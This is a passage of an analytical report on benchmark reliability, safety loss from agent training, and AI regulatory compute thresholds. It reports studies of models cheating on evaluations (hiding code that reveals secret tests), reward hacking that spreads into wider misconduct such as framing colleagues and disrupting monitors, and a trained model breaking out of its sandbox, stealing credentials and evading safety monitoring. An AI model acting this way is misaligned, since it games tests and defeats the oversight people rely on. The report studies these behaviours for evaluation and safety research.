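Evaluators can go wrong by treating a high coding score as evidence that a model is good at most kinds of work, just as they can miss a skill such as hacking by watching only general scores. Companies have used coding scores in wider judgements for some time. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for "Model Autonomy". OpenAI thus used the benchmark, which tests bug repair in Python libraries, to help judge how far a model could act on its own.

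### What METR's time horizon measures

One of the best-known measures of progress in AI agents is also based mostly on software tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes task difficulty, and a model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person would.

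METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much as Epoch AI does for ECI:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of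 about 24 minutes or less.

The suite has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. They are self-contained and a program can check whether they were done successfully, so they would also suit RLVR. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. Its human times come from people who had never seen the project, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

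Results are uneven even within the suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a task's length is a poor predictor of whether GPT-5 could do it.

METR's original suite also had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counts just 14 that take one to four hours, although the best models' horizons fell in that range during 2025. Training that happened to cover a few of those tasks could have raised a model's measured horizon considerably. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, horizons still doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This supports the long-term trend, though the old and new trends share their earliest estimates, and individual models' estimates could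 still be wrong.

### The same models on other tasks

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly by working backwards from published scores and estimates of how long people take to answer the questions.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest programming, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
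| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a car (Tesla's software) | Measured by a different method | Doubled about every 20 months |

These ratios mean that a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of one to two and a half minutes when operating a computer. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software. Coding benchmarks were therefore a fair guide to how fast models were improving at computer use, but a very poor guide to how capable they were at it.

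The size of the gap is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, and had to assume that β was 0.6. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so models may have chosen the right action but failed to carry it out. But scores were also low on WebArena, which gives agents the underlying structure of a web page.

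These ratios describe models from early 2025 and are probably out of date. METR still cites the comparison in its tracker, which has updates to May 2026, and predicts that horizons across all economically valuable work will range over several orders of magnitude. The nine benchmarks did not test most of the key skills in management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on.

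### When the test resembles the training too closely

A coding score can even overstate coding ability. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 problems from public repositories that developers also use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the problem description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

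OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem, to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini did so for one problem after GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID number.

Unfair tests lower scores and remembered solutions raise them, so together they make differences between the best models hard to interpret. About 82 problems in the audit were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a guess about when a later version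 of the software had added a parameter that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and teams of five engineers found 249. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

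A top score of 80% is suspiciously high. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often blamed weak tests, which would let an incomplete solution pass. Most of the other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, demanded something that the instructions omitted or contradicted. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be around 75%. Unless the engineers were too strict, models that score 80% must have guessed some of the hidden requirements or seen the code before. Guessing seems more likely, because OpenAI's earlier check found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-Bench Pro. Models can get better at such guessing with practice, because training on software tasks rewards them for working out what a hidden test will check.

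This also affects the Surge AI studies, which used SWE-Bench Pro to compare models before and after training. Impossible tasks would only have made the gains look smaller. But if training made the models better at guessing what a test checks for, part of the improvement would not help a customer.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 has little in common with software repair. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the test games semi-private, which makes it hard to memorise them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two sets of scores for it, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

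| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward for the model. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress a long history into a summary. With these features, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without them.

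On the standard harness, the only one that allows a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In its launch post, OpenAI presented the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling, and many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage.

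OpenAI has a reasonable case for its settings, though it also benefits from the higher score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's launch, explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with these features and includes them in its products, so a customer's experience will be closer to the higher score.

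The standard score is still the better evidence of how Astra performs with software that its developer did not design for it. The drop from 99.9% to 62.7% means that users cannot assume Astra will perform as well in an unfamiliar harness as it does in OpenAI's own. It doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at reasoning, since a person who kept losing their memory would also play badly.

Even the like-for-like jump does not imply an equally large general improvement. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra made up fewer facts and did better at long office tasks, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, so the old one may have been too easy to show some of Astra's progress. ARC Prize does not claim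 that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### What if the model cheats?

A score also depends on what the evaluator does about attempts that break the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

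| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates of GPT-5.6's ability differ in whether they count attempts that involved cheating as successes, count them as failures, or leave them out. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three robust. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the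 data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

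METR does not say whether training caused the cheating, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. But a model that learned reward hacking in its training environments could do the same on a benchmark. If nobody read its attempts, it would seem more capable than it is at the kind of work its developer trained it to do.

### Research that no program can grade

If automatic grading inflates scores, agents should do worse when experts judge their work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question,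 six days including an extension, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in their harness. This surprised the study's team, since nine of the 11 members who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

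The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

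These failures came from a lack of judgement about which idea deserved more work and when to start again, not from weak engineering. A benchmark such as SWE-bench hardly tests this judgement, because someone has already chosen the problem and written the tests that define success. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's model or an unsuitable harness.

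Two papers are a very small sample, however. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors spent months on theirs, so a capable person might also have failed in that time. Two of the study's leaders, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are known for the view that AI will change society more gradually than many expect, a view Narayanan defends in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The team published the reviews, and the logs for one of the papers, so others can check its interpretation.

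Evidence from everyday use inside AI companies covers far more tasks but is harder to interpret. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of OpenAI research tasks that agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than predicted by METR's trend or by the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. He had already argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

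Naam compares real results with projections, so his argument counts more against extending METR's line into the future than against METR's measurements. Four months is also a short period. Staff choose which tasks to give an agent, so if they hand over harder work as models improve, the success rate could stay level while ability rises.

### Do rising scores elsewhere answer the worry?

Defenders of benchmarks can point to higher scores on tests that training could not have included. The Surge models improved on coding benchmarks released after the company had collected its training data, and Astra's like-for-like gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from unfamiliar games. General indices have risen too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that a later METR investigation of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October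 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's progress on ECI had also roughly doubled in speed.

These results are good evidence against the claim that models merely memorise tests, and they make it unlikely that all the progress is confined to bug repair. They are weaker evidence of progress on work that is hard to grade, because the new tests and the general indices consist largely of self-contained tasks with a definite score. An index can combine hundreds of such benchmarks and still contain very little work like choosing a research direction. The METR finding doesn't contradict Naam's, since one concerns benchmark progress at Anthropic and the other concerns real tasks at OpenAI and Google.

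A high coding score is reasonable evidence that a model will do well at other clearly specified computer work, provided it runs in a suitable harness and someone has checked its attempts for cheating. It is much weaker evidence about work where the goal is vague or only an expert can recognise success. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If the papers' original authors begin to accept the results as coding scores rise, coding benchmarks will deserve more trust as a guide to open-ended research.

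## Does agent training weaken safety behaviour that chat tests do not show?

Developers use conversations to teach most models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test the result in conversation too. Agent training rewards a model for finishing tasks, which could weaken safety in two ways. First, harmless training tasks never call for a refusal, so a model that practises them for long enough may stop refusing harmful requests. Second, a flawed grader can reward cheating, and the model may then misbehave in unrelated situations. Repairing every grader would prevent the cheating but not the loss of refusals.

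### Harmless tasks and lost refusals

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues tested whether five models refused fewer harmful tasks after agent training. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to imitate demonstrations of web navigation and, separately, of solving problems by writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received only the code training. The team then gave the models harmful tasks from WebDojo, its own web test, and RedCode-Exec, a public collection of coding tasks. Each entry below gives the rate before and after training.

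| Model | Harmful tasks | Completed (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
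| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but part of the increase comes from greater skill. Before training, Qwen completed 14% of the harmful web tasks and refused 3%. It failed at the other 83% without refusing, presumably because it could hardly operate a website. Training quadrupled its completion rate even though it also refused more often. On web tasks, refusals fell only in Llama, although Hahm and colleagues describe the fall as consistent. The percentages fit a test of 63 tasks, so GLM's small rise is a single extra refusal. The code results are better evidence that training reduces refusals, because the refusal rate fell in all five models, although by only about three percentage points in Qwen and GPT-4o-mini.

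The results of these small tests are also unstable. The fine-tuned Llama completes 61.9% of harmful web tasks in the paper's main results but 76.2% in the baseline for a later experiment.

Training on ordinary, non-agent data can also have this effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on Dolly, a collection of requests and answers. Their replies to harmful requests became substantially more harmful. Greater skill can have a similar effect even when agents refuse as often as before. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the written instructions that agents follow, keeping revisions that helped with harmless tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 9.6 points on average, but the agents also committed more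 safety violations when they received harmful requests.

Hahm and colleagues' remedy changes the first few words of a reply. Before training, Llama began every refusal in WebDojo with "I cannot". Afterwards, it gave a high probability to words that begin an action. When the team placed "I can't" at the start of each reply, the trained model refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had another model write better openings, five per round for 20 rounds, and scored each one on harmful tasks refused plus harmless tasks completed. The best openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on the web and 44.6% in code, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8%. Since a few added words restored so many refusals, training probably left the model able to recognise harmful requests but made it less likely to refuse them.

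### Refusals that fail once a search begins

Imitation generally causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, so a model trained with reinforcement learning might keep more of its refusal behaviour. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that this held only in ordinary tests. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions with a search engine, and rewarded correct answers in the right format.

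After search training, Qwen scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, up from 91.8, and Llama scored 97.1, up from 96.2. In a typical case, a trained model declined to explain money laundering and searched for its legal consequences instead. But this safer behaviour depended on the model refusing first. When a short prompt made it search straight away, its queries closely followed the harmful request, and it went on to make more harmful searches. Yang and colleagues rated the safety of the queries up to 69.6% lower than for the same models before search training.

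The researchers attribute this to the reward. A query that closely matches the question usually finds the answer, so training reinforces close matches, and none of the training questions required the model to hold back. GRPO weakened safety behaviour more than PPO, another reinforcement learning method. The researchers suspect this is because GRPO gives every token equal credit, which also reinforces the wording of the search query.

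The trained Llama model also wrote harmful queries without the special prompt, in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that measured only refusals. The experiment covers search rather than coding, and the team did not test the safeguards in commercial products. But it compares the same models before and after agent training, so it is better evidence of that training's effect than a comparison of finished products.

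Developers can build a remedy into the training. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied harmful queries, then reduced the reward when a query moved the model towards that pattern. Within 200 training steps, query safety returned to its original level, with no loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) proposes rewarding safe tool use and appropriate refusals directly, based on the whole attempt. Agent training may not always cause such losses. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which the effects of safety training persisted after agents were later trained for helpfulness, although the balance between safety and helpfulness differed from that in chat.

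### A gap without any further training

Larger models can also refuse in chat and then act unsafely with tools, even when researchers test them exactly as released. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat. Another gave the model tools, such as one that places a trade and one that changes a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against fixed rules, so that a call with an empty approval field, for example, counted as unsafe. The team's main measure was:

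unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal / all harmful requests refused in chat

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call despite a chat refusal (%) | The same, with a safety reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 4 |

Qwen and the much larger Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made an unsafe call more than twice as often. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

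Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring the signal prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

Other tests show the same gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that six models sometimes refused a request in words while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. This still happened in 219 cases when the instructions stressed safety. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), the commercial models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 let through between 21.3% and 44.1% of harmful requests when they had a tool.

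None of these comparisons shows that agent training caused the gap. The developers may never have taught the models to apply refusals to tool calls, in which case agent training had no such behaviour to weaken. Having tools available may also weaken refusals directly. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that read images more often failed to refuse when they used tools, partly because the original request became less prominent as tool results accumulated. Repeating the request and image before the final answer recovered some of the lost refusals without changing the model's parameters.

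### When training rewards cheating

Training a model on one kind of harmful behaviour can lead to others. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models also gave malicious advice and expressed hostility towards humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. The training examples were harmful, so the result doesn't imply that training on ordinary coding tasks has the same effect.

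Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in conditions closer to real training. The researchers told models about possible cheats, through documents or instructions, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. After safety training on chat-style prompts, they behaved well again in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

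One remedy from this research is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe the cheat as permitted. This is meant to stop a model that learns the cheat from also learning to break rules in general. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the technique as a backup to checking the training environments for flaws. Anthropic found and fixed numerous flaws through those checks before training but missed others.

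The UK AI Security Institute repeated the coding experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom). The study used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Its environments contained hard programming-contest problems and let a model make the tests report success without solving the problem. When the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had only read about the cheats in about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

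Wider misconduct was patchy. These are the rates for the Olmo models trained on the documents, with two runs of each size:

| Run | Average over six tests (%) | Betley and colleagues' questions (%) | Disrupting a monitor (%) | Framing a colleague (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
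| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the misconduct occurred in the framing test, and the rate differed by 26 points between two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A comparison model trained with the cheats disabled also drifted towards misconduct, so the 7-billion-parameter model's increase is less certain than it appears in the table. In the larger Olmo model, reading the documents had already raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning. Cheating can lead to other misconduct, but the experiment doesn't support a single estimate of how often.

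Models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages drift from an earlier model, still learned to cheat. The penalty unexpectedly made their written reasoning more likely to describe an honest attempt at the problem, so anyone monitoring only that reasoning would have been more likely to miss the cheating. The models did show less misconduct elsewhere.

Anthropic has since tested a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of a model in Anthropic's large Opus class on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the trained model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried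 out an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus differs from the models that Betley and colleagues described because its misconduct had a purpose. Its reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. It appeared to behave well in tests that had no obvious grader and did not reward misconduct. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it has seen related reasoning in training checkpoints of several leading models, which explicitly considered what their grader would reward.

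The comparison with the starting version can't separate the effects of cheating from the effects of so much extra reinforcement learning. Training a second copy for equally long on repaired environments would separate them. Qi and colleagues call the link to recent security incidents tentative. They also deliberately chose flawed environments, which would make up a smaller share of a normal training run.

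### Why more chat questions don't help

A language model's behaviour depends on the text in its context. Safety training on conversations makes the model more likely to refuse when that text resembles a chat without tools, while agent training makes it more likely to act when the text resembles a list of tools or the output of a command. Both kinds of training can succeed in their own setting without covering cases where the two conflict. A chat test resembles the safety training, so it measures the model where that training worked best, but a customer's coding agent works in conditions closer to the agent training.

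Adding more questions to a chat test won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only in agent tasks. If a model behaves well in every conversation but misbehaves in one agent task out of five, ten thousand chat questions will reveal nothing, while ten agent tasks have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of revealing at least one case.

Gulati and Raval found a similar gap between tests in a small model that reads images. They trained Gemma 3 4B on faces paired with racist replies, then tested it on unrelated questions. A judging model scored its answers 70.71 out of 100 for misalignment when the questions included pictures and 41.19 when they were text only. With the smallest training adjustment, the text score was 1.19, barely distinguishable from normal, while the picture score was 39.12. The paper also reports 39.12 for a different experiment, in which 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two figures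 may be a mistake. The gap between 70.71 and 41.19 doesn't depend on that figure. The model answered questions and took no actions, so the study applies to agents only by analogy.

Anthropic's risk update distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which bad aims influence most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Coherent misalignment would be more dangerous but easier to find, because many different tests could trigger it. A model with context-dependent misalignment may pass even demanding tests because it really does behave well in nearly all of them.

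Anthropic tested its audit on a model that it had deliberately trained to insert bugs into code. The model did this only after using the same memory file across several sessions. The audit missed the behaviour, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actual work did detect the bugs. Such monitoring covers the conditions in which an agent works, but it catches misconduct only after it has happened.

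Testing before training may not give enough warning either. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measured tendency to use the harmful exploit that the environments rewarded. By the end of training they differed substantially in this tendency, and samples of their earlier behaviour had not shown which models would develop it.

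### How training can spoil its own tests

Evaluators could respond to these gaps by adding agent tasks to the safety tests. If the developer then trains on those tasks, or on close copies, the model may learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A developer can also fit the model to a test without training on it, by repeatedly adjusting the training until the score improves.

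To limit the risk, Anthropic separates its data into three layers. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, engineers build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from different situations. Engineers keep the audits and monitoring out of this process so they can serve as a final check. The arrangement is sensible, but outsiders have only the company's account of how strictly it follows these rules, and the public version of the report has redactions.

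According to the same report, a mistake gave the program that calculated the reward access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The mistake affected computer use, office tasks and a small group of science and engineering environments, which together make up much of the agent training outside coding. Basing rewards on a model's reasoning can teach it to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic doesn't know how far this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

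Anthropic's evaluation suite also missed the most worrying actions by early versions of Mythos Preview, which staff saw later during complex internal use. The company responded with new training environments that penalised gaining unauthorised access, destructive clean-up and going beyond the assigned task. It designed them to differ from its evaluations and gave no reward for finishing the task, because such a reward could have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly. Anthropic believes that its earlier training covered such situations too thinly, and that errors in the earlier environments may also have contributed. If so, too little safety training and faulty rewards could both have affected the same model.

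### Agents that go beyond their permitted targets

Qi and colleagues based two of their simulations on reported security incidents. In one, based on incidents reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Hacker-Opus was told that it had access to the real internet but must not target anything outside the test. It attacked another organisation's systems anyway, even after describing them as real.

The other simulation drew on an incident reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models and data. Hacker-Opus stole credentials for its computing cluster, moved through the cluster, used Hugging Face to look for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In a third simulation, Hacker-Opus read notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared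 to be real, then attacked it to get the answer key.

These simulations make it plausible that rewarding cheating during training contributed to the real incidents, but they don't show that concentrating training on agent work caused those incidents. Testing that would require a comparison model trained on a broader mix of work with equally flawed grading.

Developers can also miss real incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Its first search of the records missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that case in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

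## Would current testing rules notice a specialised model, and what would?

Laws and company policies decide which models need safety testing mainly by how much computing power went into training them or by what they can do. Computing power is easier to measure, but a little extra training can greatly improve a model's skill in one field.

### Rules that count computing power

The European Union's AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Three thresholds matter here:

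- **10²³ operations:** A model above this level that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
- **10²⁵ operations:** The Act presumes that a model above this level is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.
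- **One third of the original compute:** A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

The first threshold has an exception for narrow models. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, even though it produces text. A company that trained a model from scratch for one dangerous task might argue that the model falls outside the rules for the same reason. Today's coding agents could hardly qualify for this exception, because they start from general language models and can still do many other things.

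The one-third rule applies only when a different company does the extra training. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat every later stage as part of the same model, so extra coding training adds to the compute counted towards the 10²⁵ threshold but never creates a new model to classify. Above that threshold, the developer must assess risks throughout the model's life, which in principle covers later training. The guidelines suggest thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions, but they don't specify which training stages should lead to new tests.

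The counting rules also treat similar training methods differently. A developer that trains several specialists need not count the compute used to train them if it distils them into one student, as Xiaomi does, but must count it if it averages their parameters into the student, as Kuaishou did. Two models with much the same skills could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a higher threshold. As enacted in 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model above this threshold or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

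A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as developers use more compute. According to an analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's 10²⁵ threshold applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed but could cover hundreds within a few years. Article 51 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged one. A higher threshold would cover fewer ordinary models but would be even less likely to catch a small run of specialised training.

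### A training run below every threshold

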